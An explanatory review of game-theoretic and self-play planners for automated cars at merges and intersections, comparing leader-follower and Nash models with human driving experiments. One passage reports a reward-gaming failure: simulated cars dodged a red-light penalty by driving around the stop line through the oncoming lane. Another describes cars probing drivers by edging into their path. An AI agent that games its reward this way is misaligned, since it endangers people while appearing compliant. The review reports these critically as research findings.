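In self-play, a network learns to drive among copies of itself. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a single network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. Each road user gets its own random reward weights for things such as reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, so some drive cautiously and a few will drive against traffic. The network receives the weights and goal of the road user it is controlling, but not those of the others.

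Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. When a simulated car moves into a lane, its later reward depends on whether the driver behind made room, so the network learns a value for the move that accounts for how that driver reacts, without computing a best response. Each update treats the other vehicles' current behaviour as fixed and no vehicle as the leader, so if training converges, the result should resemble a Nash equilibrium between feedback policies.

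Self-play also avoids the error in the cut-in example. The network tries cutting in on every kind of driver without knowing which kind it is facing, so if half of them never yielded, it would learn that proportion. But the proportions come from the random weights the designers chose, and real traffic may have a different mix.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. In a test where an obstruction forces several highway lanes into one, cars in the leftmost lane still failed regularly after three million kilometres of training, but every car got through after 90 million.

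The network, trained without human driving data, beat the best previous results on three benchmarks. In nuPlan it collided 15 times in 1,118 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues considered none of the collisions its fault. In Waymax, which is built on Waymo's recordings, it collided 187 times in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged five of the collisions avoidable. In a long simulation it drove more than three million kilometres between incidents. For reference, they note that human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash.

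The two distances aren't comparable, because the long simulation filled the roads with copies of the same network, all set to put safety first. The three benchmarks used other kinds of traffic, but no human drivers responded to the car in those tests either. Vehicles in nuPlan and Waymax followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, and those in CARLA followed hand-written rules.

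A merge can have two Nash equilibria, one where the ramp car goes first and one where it waits. Copies of one network trained by self-play could all settle on the ramp car going first and never collide with each other, but endanger people who expect it to wait. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce effective but "alien" conventions that don't fit with how people drive, and they add a small amount of human driving data to prevent this. *SPACeR* (2025) pursues the same aim by rewarding resemblance to a large reference model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) uses no demonstrations, on the grounds that imitating recorded driving keeps self-play from exploring beyond it.

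In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a network given the exact positions of everything around the car learns to drive by self-play and is then used to train a second network to drive from camera images. With some adaptation, the second network also drove robustly from real-world observations.

Gigaflow's results have been hard to repeat. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used a similar method to train two networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them. The networks scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. But they were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's network, trained on 630 and 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500, and had never trained on CARLA's maps, so their lower scores may not be due to the method.

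The reward caused some of the failures. In about 16 percent of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, the car had gone around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the penalty applied only to crossing the line. Other failures came from meeting unfamiliar drivers. When the car pulled out to pass and met an oncoming vehicle, both braked in time but then stayed stopped. The oncoming vehicle might have made room if a copy of the same network had been driving it, but CARLA's vehicles follow fixed rules.

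## Who leads, and what the other driver wants

The leader's problem assumes that the other driver follows and that the planner knows that driver's cost. On the road, both are guesses. The quadratic merge shows what can happen when the guess about roles is wrong. If the main-lane driver leads, that driver makes way by 0.4, the merging car's best response is a push of 1.2, and the two costs swap. Now suppose each driver privately chooses a role and acts on it without waiting to see what the other does.

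| Merging car | Main-lane driver | Push $u$ | Way made $v$ | Merging car's cost | Main-lane driver's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | Follows | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Follows | Leads | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| Leads | Leads | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Follows | Follows | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If both drivers act as leaders, each incurs twice the loss they expected, because their push exceeds the available room by 1.2 instead of 0.8. If both act as followers, they arrive at the team plan by accident, since each leaves room for a leader who isn't there. This works only because these drivers can yield by degrees, whereas at a crossing where each car must either go or stop, two followers both stop.

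### Signs of who goes first

Traffic law settles who leads in many of these cases. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, use right-of-way rules to assign a leader and a follower in each pair of cars. If both cars are inside the intersection, the one nearer its exit leads. If only one has entered, it leads. If neither has, the one nearer the entrance leads. If the cars are level, the one on the right leads, and if that doesn't settle it, a car going straight leads one that is turning. They chose a Stackelberg game because it gives one player an advantage, as the right of way does.

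Right-of-way rules don't always put the cars in order. When four cars reach a four-way intersection at the same moment, each has another on its right, so every car leads one neighbour and follows another. Li, Yao and colleagues note that human drivers also find this situation hard, and that it can end with nobody moving.

They also doubt that a follower can see the leader's action before responding, because drivers react with a delay. Their follower therefore chooses the action with the best worst case over everything the leader might do, and the leader plans around that choice. In the quadratic merge, a follower who thinks any push from 0 to 2 is possible makes way by 1. The leader then pushes at 1.5, which gives costs of 0.50 for the leader and 1.25 for the follower. Within a single decision, this follower's action doesn't depend on the leader's plan, so the influence term is zero and the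 leader is planning around a cautious forecast. Influence returns only at the next step, when the follower sees where the leader has gone.

Where a regulator exists, it can announce the order of play, but nobody does this for drivers at a motorway ramp. *Who Plays First?* (Hu, Dragotto and colleagues, 2024) computes the order with the lowest total cost for aircraft on collision courses, and a controller broadcasts it. Eight aircraft have 40,320 possible orders, so the algorithm rules out most of them without solving each game.

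In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) accept that a Stackelberg game suits a four-way stop, where cars cross in order of arrival. But they argue that in many other situations it is unclear who should lead. They therefore solve for the Nash equilibrium, letting each driver readjust to the other so that neither has indirect control over the other.

Simultaneous choice has its own weakness because nothing in the game breaks a tie. Li, Yao and colleagues describe an earlier model in which cars chose "Stop" or "Go" simultaneously, and almost half of the simulated runs with six cars ended in deadlock. They blame the small number of options and the use of payoffs that didn't account for how the cars were moving, so the result doesn't show that every Nash planner is prone to deadlock.

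### Two small cars at a crossing

*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) compares the two kinds of game directly, using two one-tenth-scale cars on fixed straight paths that cross. Each car's controller chooses one acceleration from a short list, on the assumption that the car will hold it for 1.5 seconds, modelled in steps of 0.1 seconds. The cost adds up deviations from a desired speed, the effort of accelerating, and a penalty that rises as the distance between the cars' centres falls further below a safe minimum. The controller repeats the calculation 100 times a second.

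With so few options the controller can check every pair of accelerations. The Nash version picks the pair that minimises

$$F = \sum_{i}\big(J_{\text{speed},i} + J_{\text{effort},i}\big) + J_{\text{collision}},$$

where the collision penalty, which both cars share, appears only once. If one car changes its acceleration, $F$ changes by as much as that car's own cost, so the pair with the lowest $F$ is a Nash equilibrium. The quadratic merge has a function of this kind too, $(u-2)^2 + v^2 + (u-v)^2$, and its minimum is the Nash pair. (The team plan counts the shared danger term twice, once for each driver, which is why its push is gentler.)

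The Stackelberg version solves the leader's problem by the same exhaustive check. Kataria and colleagues set each car's role by hand before the run.

| Test | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, cars level | Both stop and stay stopped | Both stop and stay stopped |
| Nash, one car with an advantage | One passes first | One passes first |
| Leader and follower, cars level | Leader goes, follower yields | Leader goes, follower yields |
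| Two leaders | One yields | Collision |
| Two followers | Not tested | Both stop |
| Leader meets a car that holds its speed | Leader yields | Leader yields |

In the second test, one car started 0.4 metres per second faster in simulation, and 20 centimetres nearer the crossing on hardware. Either advantage was enough to determine which car went first. Kataria and colleagues attribute the standstill between Nash cars with no such advantage to their identical cost functions. The action model may contribute, because a car that must hold one acceleration for the whole planning horizon can't plan to wait for the other to pass and then set off.

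The last test shows that a leader can still yield. The leader expected the other car to respond, but stopped when the predicted collision penalty became too high. In a further hardware test, the other car approached fast and then braked. The Nash controller and the Stackelberg follower stayed stopped after the danger had passed, while the Stackelberg leader went ahead.

Kataria and colleagues attribute the leaders' collision to errors in the cars' estimates of position and speed, which their simulation left out. But the simulated cars must have overlapped too, because their centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other and a one-tenth-scale car is several tens of centimetres long. When the roles matched, the centres stayed at least 1.26 metres apart. The paper describes the overlapping run as safe because one car yielded. The conflicting roles look like the main cause of both collisions,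 and estimation errors a smaller one than the paper suggests.

Both controllers ran fast enough on the cars' own processors. The Nash controller took about 0.04 milliseconds per decision and the Stackelberg controller about 0.28, with a maximum of 0.76 against a limit of 10. These times are for two cars with one acceleration each. The collision shows that two leaders can crash, but not how often they would, because Kataria and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each hardware test and no human drove in any of them.

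The choice of game is harder with more cars. According to Kataria and colleagues, *Nash or Stackelberg?* (Bateman and colleagues, 2024) compared games at simulated intersections on safety, travel efficiency and computing time. It found that a Nash game among all the cars may handle traffic violations better than pairwise games, but takes longer to compute as cars are added.

In a pairwise game, the automated car plays against each neighbour separately. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes how it then takes the most cautious of the resulting actions. With five possible accelerations per car, five neighbours require 125 combinations, whereas a single game among all six cars has 15,625. However, the pairwise method ignores how the neighbours affect each other. For example, the automated car will wait for a car that has priority over it,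 even if that car is itself waiting for a third.

### Reading a role from behaviour

In *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) treat each driver's role as a hidden fact that the planner can infer during the merge, instead of deciding in advance who leads. The merging car is on a ramp that is about to end beside a busy lane. A "leader" in that lane is a driver who intends to proceed. A "follower" intends to yield, and chooses actions by the same cautious worst-case rule that Li, Yao and colleagues use.

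For each role $\sigma$, the controller predicts where the other car should be at the next step. It then compares the prediction with what happened and updates its belief:

$$P_t(\sigma) = \frac{N(r_\sigma)\,P_{t-1}(\sigma)}{\sum_{\sigma'} N(r_{\sigma'})\,P_{t-1}(\sigma')}.$$

Here $r_\sigma$ is the prediction error under role $\sigma$ and $N$ is a normal density centred on zero, so a role with a smaller prediction error gains probability. Suppose a leader would drive at 15 metres per second and a follower at 13, the car is actually doing 13.5, and errors have a standard deviation of 1. The observation is 2.7 times as likely for a follower, which raises the probability that the driver is a follower from 50 to 73 percent. Two more observations like it raise the probability to 88 and then 95 percent.

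The controller has 162 trajectories to choose from, including some that start a lane change and then abandon it, and assumes that each nearby driver has 81. Computing both roles' choices online would take too long, so Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate them. The controller picks the trajectory with the highest expected reward, given its beliefs, among those with at most a 10 percent predicted chance of an unsafe state with any of the cars. In the example, the controller would have to wait for the third observation before making a merge that is safe only if the driver yields.

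Liu and colleagues tested this on 198 merges recorded on US Highway 101 during the morning rush. They replaced the merging driver with their controller and let every other car follow its recorded path. The controller merged in 193 cases, ran out of lane in four and collided in one. Decisions took 0.26 seconds on average. It failed mostly because its confidence about a driver stayed too low, or because the traffic left no safe gap.

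Since the recorded cars couldn't react, a driver who had slowed to let the human merge slowed at the same moment in the test, wherever the controller had put its car. The 97.5 percent success rate is therefore good evidence of how well the controller reads drivers and picks gaps, but it doesn't show whether those drivers would have responded to it as predicted. In separate simulations, the other drivers did react when they were meant to yield, using an ordinary car-following formula. In one of these, all three drivers were keeping 1.5 seconds behind the car in front. The controller took the second driver for a follower and merged ahead of it. The merge succeeded, but the inferred role reflected a large gap rather than a willingness to let someone in.

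Driving policies trained by reinforcement learning can also infer roles. In *TSC* (2026), each simulated car estimates the probability that it should yield to a neighbour, and treats that neighbour as a leader only if the probability exceeds one half by a set margin. Without the margin, the roles could flip from one moment to the next when the estimate is close to one half.

### Persuading a driver to follow

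Liu and colleagues assume that a driver's role stays the same throughout a merge. He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, let it change, which gives the automated car a way to become the leader. Their simulated driver watches the automated car, infers its role with the same kind of belief update, and tends to take the opposite one. If the car looks more like a leader than a follower, a driver who was leading becomes a follower with probability $p_a$, so

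$$P(\text{driver leads next}) = (1 - p_a)\,P(\text{driver leads now}).$$

The planner divides its five-second horizon into two parts. For the first part, it predicts that the other driver will keep their present role. It then calculates what the driver would conclude from the car's planned motion, applies the switching probability, and predicts the second part under each possible new role. A plan that maintains speed towards the crossing can score well because it makes the car look like a leader, which makes the driver more likely to slow down. The planner also limits the predicted chance of an unsafe state to 2 percent.

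He and colleagues simulated an intersection where each car starts about 20 metres from the crossing point at about 4 metres per second. Each percentage below comes from 1,000 runs with varied starting conditions.

| Planner | Assumed $p_a$ | Driver's real $p_a$ | Automated car first, driver starts as leader | Automated car first, driver starts as follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role game without persuasion | – | 1.00 | 0.0% | 97.9% |
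| Persuasive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% | 96.4% |
| Persuasive | 1.00 | 0.30 | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| Persuasive | 0.98 | 1.00 | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| Persuasive | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.0% | 38.9% |

Overestimating the driver's willingness to switch did little harm, presumably because a reluctant driver gets another chance to switch at every update. Underestimating it by 0.05 ended persuasion altogether. He and colleagues attribute this to the safety limit. If the planner is sure that the driver is leading, an assumed $p_a$ of 0.98 leaves a 2 percent chance that the driver won't switch, which the limit just allows. At 0.95 the chance is 5 percent, so the limit rules out any plan that needs the driver to yield.

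No run ended in a collision, but the simulated driver followed the model the planner used, except for the value of $p_a$. The simulations also had only one persuader. Two cars running this planner would each try to look like the leader, which is how the one-tenth-scale cars collided.

### How much a driver cares about others

Even if it is clear who leads, the leader still needs to know the follower's cost, and behaviour alone may not distinguish a driver's role from their cost. In the quadratic merge, a main-lane driver makes way by 0.80 if they follow and care only about their own cost, and by 0.86 if they lead but weigh the merging car's cost equally with their own. A planner therefore can't infer from about that much room whether the driver is a follower or a considerate leader.

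Schwarting and colleagues leave roles out and estimate the consideration. They borrow a measure from social psychology, social value orientation, which expresses how a person divides rewards between themselves and someone else as an angle $\varphi$. The driver maximises

$$g = \cos\varphi \times r_{\text{own}} + \sin\varphi \times r_{\text{other}}.$$

At an angle of 0 degrees, the driver is egoistic and ignores the other driver's reward. At 45 degrees, which psychologists call prosocial, the driver weighs both rewards equally, and at 90 degrees the driver is altruistic and counts only the other's reward. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss. According to the studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40 percent are individualistic, so a planner that treats every driver as egoistic will often be wrong.

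Applied to the main-lane driver in the quadratic merge, the formula gives a best response of

$$v^*(u) = \frac{\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi}{2\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi}\;u.$$

| Main-lane driver | $\varphi$ | Way made per unit of push | Leader's best push | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1/2 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 2/3 | 1.8 | 0.40 |
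| Altruistic | 90° | 1 | 2.0 | 0.00 |

One number, the angle, therefore covers the range from a driver who won't give way at all to one who matches the push completely. To estimate it on the road, Schwarting and colleagues predict the driver's trajectory for a range of angles and compare each prediction with what the driver did. The closer the match, the more probable the angle. The automated car then computes a Nash equilibrium with the estimated angles, carries out the first step of the resulting plan and repeats the process.

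They tested the predictions on 92 merges from the Highway 101 recordings, which they had also used to learn the drivers' reward functions. They compared the game with a method in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. If that method's mean squared position error is set to 1, the error of the game with egoistic drivers was 0.947. Giving each driver the single angle that fitted best over the whole merge lowered the error to 0.821, and updating the angle throughout lowered it to 0.753. The game alone accounts for about 5 of the 25 percentage points of improvement, and most of the rest comes from knowing how considerate each driver is.

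The updated angles are hard to interpret as a personality trait. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues show in detail, the main-lane driver is egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial at five, when the gap opens, and egoistic again once the other car has merged. People's values don't usually change that quickly, so the angle probably also reflects things the reward function leaves out, such as when the driver noticed the merging car. It can still be useful for short-term prediction, but an angle estimated in one encounter may be a poor guide to the next. The recordings also show that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them ($p < 0.002$), which could be due to their lane ending as much as to their personalities.

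*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) also uses this angle to model drivers. It argues that game-based controllers like Liu and colleagues' require a lot of computation and don't extend easily to more drivers or longer horizons.

### Why an estimate needs an interaction

A driver with an empty road ahead drives the same whether generous or selfish. In the quadratic merge, when the push is zero, the driver makes no way whatever the angle $\varphi$, so an observer learns nothing about $\varphi$. The amount of way that prosocial and egoistic drivers make differs by one sixth of the push. If observations have a standard deviation of 0.1, a push of 0.3 separates the two by half a standard deviation. Seeing exactly what a prosocial driver would do then raises the belief that the driver is prosocial from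 50 to 53 percent. A push of 1.2 separates them by two standard deviations, and the same kind of observation raises the belief to 88 percent.

Schwarting and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated merge with a nearly altruistic driver, whose true angle was 80 degrees. The estimate of this angle was inaccurate and very uncertain while the cars were far apart. It converged quickly on the true value as the automated car neared the end of its lane and the two cars began to affect each other, which left the planner little time to use it. After the merge, the estimate drifted away from the true value again.

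The automated car can bring the interaction forward by pushing a little early, to see what happens. For this purpose, a later chapter of Sadigh's dissertation replaces the single driver model with a belief $b(\theta)$ over several possible models $\theta$. The planner updates the belief with the reward model used in inverse reinforcement learning, and maximises

$$\lambda\,\big[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big] + r_R,$$

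where $r_R$ is the car's ordinary reward and $\lambda$ sets how much information is worth. $H$ is the entropy of the belief, which is highest when all the models are equally likely and zero when the planner is certain. In the example above, the small push would lower the entropy from 0.693 to 0.691 and the large one to 0.365. The information term therefore favours actions to which different drivers would respond differently.

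Entropy measures how uncertain the planner is, and reducing that uncertainty doesn't always help. In the earlier eight-step example, the leader gained from a wrong model. *When the Correct Model Fails* found that such cases were too common to ignore in simulated collision-avoidance games where the leader receives a better model partway through. Sadigh chose $\lambda$ by experiment.

Sadigh tested the method with two driver models, one attentive and one distracted, which differed in how much weight the driver gave to avoiding collisions. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Sadigh asked them to watch the road in some runs and to play a game on a phone in others. The automated car nudged towards the person's lane, braked slightly in front of them, or inched forward at an intersection. In the comparison condition, the car planned without the information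 term and only updated its belief from whatever happened.

Probing improved the estimates for both attentive and distracted drivers (interaction $F = 1444.8$, $p < 0.0001$), while the passive version sometimes confused the two. Attentive drivers slowed down or kept a larger distance when the car nudged in, and distracted drivers reacted this way much less. Once the car estimated that a driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane on the highway, and at the intersection it stopped and even backed up. The study had only eight young drivers, all on a simulator, and the planner had to choose between only two driver types. Sadigh created the distracted type by using a phone game.

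The car tests whether a driver is paying attention by moving into their path, which could cause a crash if they aren't. Sadigh reports that the car's ordinary reward, which weighed safety against progress, did not always keep it from coming dangerously close to the other vehicle or even hitting it.

Probing another driver's intentions can also help that driver. In another of Sadigh's simulations, the automated car tested whether the driver beside it meant to change into its lane by slowing down and shifting away to make room. A driver who wanted the space began to move over and completed the merge sooner than with the passive planner, although nothing in the car's reward favoured helping.

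## Do people respond as the model assumes?

In Sadigh's user studies, people moved roughly as the planner intended. The case for letting an automated car lead needs more than that. It rests on five premises:

1. The other driver can foresee the car's plan for the next second or more.
2. The driver chooses whatever response is best for them.
3. What is best for them stays the same, and the planner knows it.
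4. The driver takes the car's plan as given and doesn't try to change it.
5. The car may use all this to its own advantage.

Experiments can test everything on this list except the claim about advantage, which is a judgement about how a car should treat people.

### Two people and one merge point

Recordings of real traffic are a poor test, because cameras capture positions rather than pedal movements and nobody controls how the cars start. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) instead had nine pairs of volunteers, with an average age of 25, drive a simulated merge together. Partners sat in the same room but could not see or hear each other, and each watched both cars from above on a screen. The cars left a tunnel at about 10 metres per second, 50 metres before the merge point. The drivers controlled only the accelerator and brake, and neither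 had the right of way. They were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, which carried a 20-second penalty.

In every trial, the cars would have collided if neither driver had reacted. The researchers varied the difference between the cars' speeds (0 or 0.8 metres per second) and the projected lead (0, 2 or 4 metres), which is how far ahead one car would be at the merge point if both held their speed. Each pair drove each of 11 combinations ten times. Of the 990 merges, 28 ended in a collision.

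Who went first depended mostly on the cars' starting positions and speeds. In five of the ten combinations that gave the cars different starts, the same side went first every time, whichever pair was driving. In a sixth, the same side went first all but once, and in the other four, one side went first in a large majority of trials. Each extra metre of projected lead multiplied a driver's odds of going first by about 3.2. For the same projected lead, the faster car usually went second, because it had started further from the merge point.

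Siebinga and colleagues conclude that differences between drivers affect which car goes first only when neither car has a clear advantage. If so, a planner often needs to know little about the other driver's character. But their design favours this result because, apart from one even start, they left out the starting combinations where a pilot experiment suggested that the advantage passes from one driver to the other. A planner most needs to know who will yield in those merges.

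The experiment partly supports the idea that drivers can foresee a plan. In most merges without a collision, when the drivers gained control, the one who ended up first accelerated and the other braked. They had formed compatible expectations before either touched a pedal. However, they had foreseen only who would go first, whereas the follower in Sadigh's planner responds to the exact path the car will take. They also had practice from 110 merges with the same partner. When the start was even and gave them no cue, they typically took longest to resolve the conflict, and they collided in 5 of 90 merges, more than in any other condition.

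### Good enough instead of best

Drivers held one acceleration for a while and then switched abruptly to another. A driver who minimised squared deviations from a desired speed would adjust the pedals smoothly. Siebinga and colleagues argue that people "satisfice", Herbert Simon's term for choosing a plan that is good enough and keeping it until it no longer is.

This is strong evidence against the smooth quadratic costs in many planners, but weaker evidence against cost minimisation in general. If each pedal adjustment takes some attention, drivers may do best by holding the pedal still, and a cost function with a fixed penalty for each adjustment could produce the same straight lines.

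For a planner, when a driver decides to brake matters more than how the braking varies over time. A driver who starts at 10 metres per second and brakes at a steady 3 metres per second squared covers 14 metres in two seconds. A driver who loses the same speed in that time by braking at 6 and easing off evenly to zero covers 12 metres. A driver who brakes at a steady 3 but decides a second later covers 18.5 metres in the same two seconds, which is 4.5 metres, or about a car's length, further than the planner expected.

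Other research also suggests that drivers do not optimise perfectly. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes drivers who use rules of thumb, weigh losses more heavily than gains and give too much weight to rare disasters. It also covers a theory in which drivers adjust their behaviour to keep their perceived risk near a personal target instead of maximising anything.

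Defenders of game-theoretic models respond by modeling the players as imperfect. *EvoQRE* (2026) starts from the observation that real drivers systematically violate perfect rationality, and uses an equilibrium in which every player follows the quantal response model. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) fits such a model to recorded trajectories and reports a 1.5 percent gain in efficiency over two baselines when cars interact. The gain is small, and efficiency doesn't measure how well a model predicts people's behavior.

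Randomness alone doesn't explain the pedal records either. A driver who made a new, slightly random choice at every step would jitter between accelerations instead of holding one. Quantal response fits better if it describes how drivers choose between whole plans, at the few moments when they decide.

### Acting when the risk gets too high

*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) proposes a different account of how two drivers negotiate a merge. Each driver has a plan for their own car and a belief about where the other car will be, with a probability distribution for each of several future moments. The drivers communicate through the motion of their cars, and each updates their belief by watching the other.

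In the example they worked out, a driver first plans four seconds of driving by minimising

$$\sum_n (v_n - v_d)^2 + a_n^2,$$

where $v_n$ is the speed at step $n$, $v_d$ the desired speed and $a_n$ the acceleration input. The formula says nothing about the other car. At every step, the driver estimates the probability that the two cars will overlap at each future moment, and takes the highest value as the perceived risk. If it is below a personal threshold, the driver keeps the plan. If it is above, the driver looks for a new plan that brings the risk back down, starting from the old one. A driver who is already slowing will therefore try slowing more before considering anything else.

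Suppose one driver's risk threshold is 0.2 and the other's is 0.5. As the cars approach, the perceived risk rises to 0.3. The first driver brakes, the risk falls, and the second driver never has to react. Neither driver has led or followed in the game-theoretic sense, or calculated a best response to the other's future path.

Siebinga and colleagues tested a later version of the model on the 990 merges. They reported the results in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), published the following year as *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior* (2024). They fitted two thresholds to each of the 18 drivers, one for acting and one for returning to normal driving. The simulated drivers collided 29 times and left an average gap of 4.8 metres, compared with 28 collisions and 4.5 metres for the people. Plotted over time, their speed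 changed in straight lines, as it had in the experiment. The model understated the effect of a speed difference on who went first, and in a few runs a simulated driver stopped completely, which no person had done.

The researchers took the thresholds from the same merges that the model then reproduced, and chose ten other parameters by hand. The result shows that a risk threshold is enough to produce this behaviour, but a cost-minimising model with as much tuning might produce it too. The threshold model also minimises a cost each time a driver replans. It differs mainly in that drivers replan only occasionally and know only what they have seen.

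Siebinga and colleagues also object that game theory does not allow players to communicate. This applies to planners like Sadigh's, in which the driver already knows the car's plan and has nothing to learn from watching it. It does not apply to He and colleagues' persuasive planner, in which the driver infers the car's role from its motion.

Two 2026 papers use similar methods. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* has language models drive both cars in the same merge and compares them with the recorded drivers. *Pride and Prejudice* links two driving simulators and asks both drivers to assess the interaction, but it had only ten participants.

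### Drivers without a fixed cost

A planner that uses one learned cost function predicts one response to each plan, apart from ties. In the dissertation *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, Siebinga (2024) tested a driver model based on inverse reinforcement learning against the highD motorway recordings and found that it generalised poorly to real driving. Drivers in those recordings also reacted differently to similar scenes. Behind a slower car, some changed lanes and others braked by varying amounts. A planner can allow for this variation by using a range of possible cost functions.

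Drivers may also act differently when they think the other car is automated. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) cites several field and simulator experiments in which people followed automated cars more closely, accepted shorter gaps or felt more comfortable around them. A cost function learned from traffic among human drivers may therefore be wrong for people who recognise an automated car.

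Scarì and colleagues then tested Sadigh's planner on 20 people in a virtual-reality merge. The participants drove in pairs, each with a headset, steering wheel and pedals. They believed they were always driving against each other, but the other car was automated in half of their 40 recorded trials. The researchers had adapted the planner to a more realistic vehicle model and retuned its reward weights, so some of its faults may come from those changes.

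There were 11 collisions with the automated car and 3 between people. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few collisions the study could easily have missed a real one. People spent longer looking at the automated car than at a human-driven one, and they felt safe less often at the end of the merge. One wrote that the car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another described abrupt changes of speed. If people can't tell what a car is about to do, its planner should not assume that they already know its plan. (The headsets showed no rear-view mirrors, which probably made every car harder to follow.)

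Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that some cars behaved differently, although nobody had told them any were automated. Five of the thirteen said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead, and seven said they became more cautious. The same driving style therefore led some people to compete and others to yield. Those who sped up to get away from the car were not taking its plan as given.

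In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that drivers respond optimally. They used data from 50 drivers who met an automated car at a four-way intersection with yield signs in virtual reality. Their response map is a linear formula that predicts the driver's acceleration from three seconds of both cars' past positions, with a reaction delay of half a second. An automated car could plan with such a map without knowing the driver's objective, but the map predicts responses only to what the car has already done.

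Each type of car, layout and order of crossing had its own fitted formula. Where no car had a clear right of way, drivers accelerated earlier if the automated car always yielded. This supports the basic claim that people adapt to how an automated car drives. The formulas' accuracy is harder to judge. On a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration), all 31 had a mean squared error below 1, but a formula that always predicted zero would have an error of at most 1.

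### A driver who does not react

In Siebinga and colleagues' merges, at least five of the 18 drivers consistently did very little to settle who went first, leaving it to their partner. A planner that leads will sometimes encounter such a driver. It may also encounter one who is looking at a phone or can't brake because another car is close behind.

In the quadratic merge, this driver has $v = 0$ whatever the push.

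| Push $u$ | How the planner chose it | Cost if the driver yields $u/2$ | Cost if the driver does not react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Forecast of $v=0$ | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 1.33 | Nash | 0.89 | 2.22 |
| 1.60 | Stackelberg | 0.80 | 2.72 |

The Stackelberg push is the best of the three if the premises hold. If they fail, it is the worst, and its danger term, $(u-v)^2$, is 2.56, four times what the planner predicted. On average, this push beats the cautious push of 1 only if more than 62 percent of drivers respond as the model predicts, and it beats the Nash push only if more than 85 percent do.

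If 5 in 18 drivers did not react and the rest yielded as predicted, the Nash push would have the lowest average cost of the three, at 1.26, compared with 1.33 for the Stackelberg push and 1.46 for the cautious push. A planner given these proportions would choose a push of 1.37, almost the same as the Nash push. The proportions are only an illustration, because a driver who did little in the experiment may have learned that their partner would always act.

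The car replans several times a second, so it can ease off when the other driver doesn't open a gap. This helps if there is still time to slow down, and if the planner treats the missing response as evidence about the driver instead of predicting the same response again at the next step.

### Charging the car for inconvenience

Even if every driver did respond as predicted, it would not follow that the car may use this to get ahead. Sadigh's planner and others like it gave cars a way to make people brake, and Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, worried that better planning was turning cars from too timid to too aggressive. They add a courtesy term to the leader's cost:

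$$J_L(u,v) + \lambda\,\max\{0,\; J_F(u,v) - J_F^{\text{base}}\}.$$

Here $J_F^{\text{base}}$ is what the other driver's cost would have been in an alternative situation, and $\lambda$ is the weight the car gives to any increase over that baseline. The car gets no bonus for reducing the driver's cost below the baseline. Sun and colleagues justify this with the finding that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

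The driver's cost can be compared with three baselines: what it would have been if the autonomous car had not been there, if the car had done everything possible to help, or if the car had carried on as before. In a simple lane change, all three give the same result, because the driver would have continued undisturbed in each case.

When a human wants to turn right into the path of an automated car coming from the left, a courteous car's choice depends on the alternative it uses to measure the human's inconvenience. If the alternative is that the car is absent or fully helpful, the human could have turned at once, so the car slows down and lets them go. If the alternative is that the car carries on, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the car goes first because doing so adds no inconvenience.

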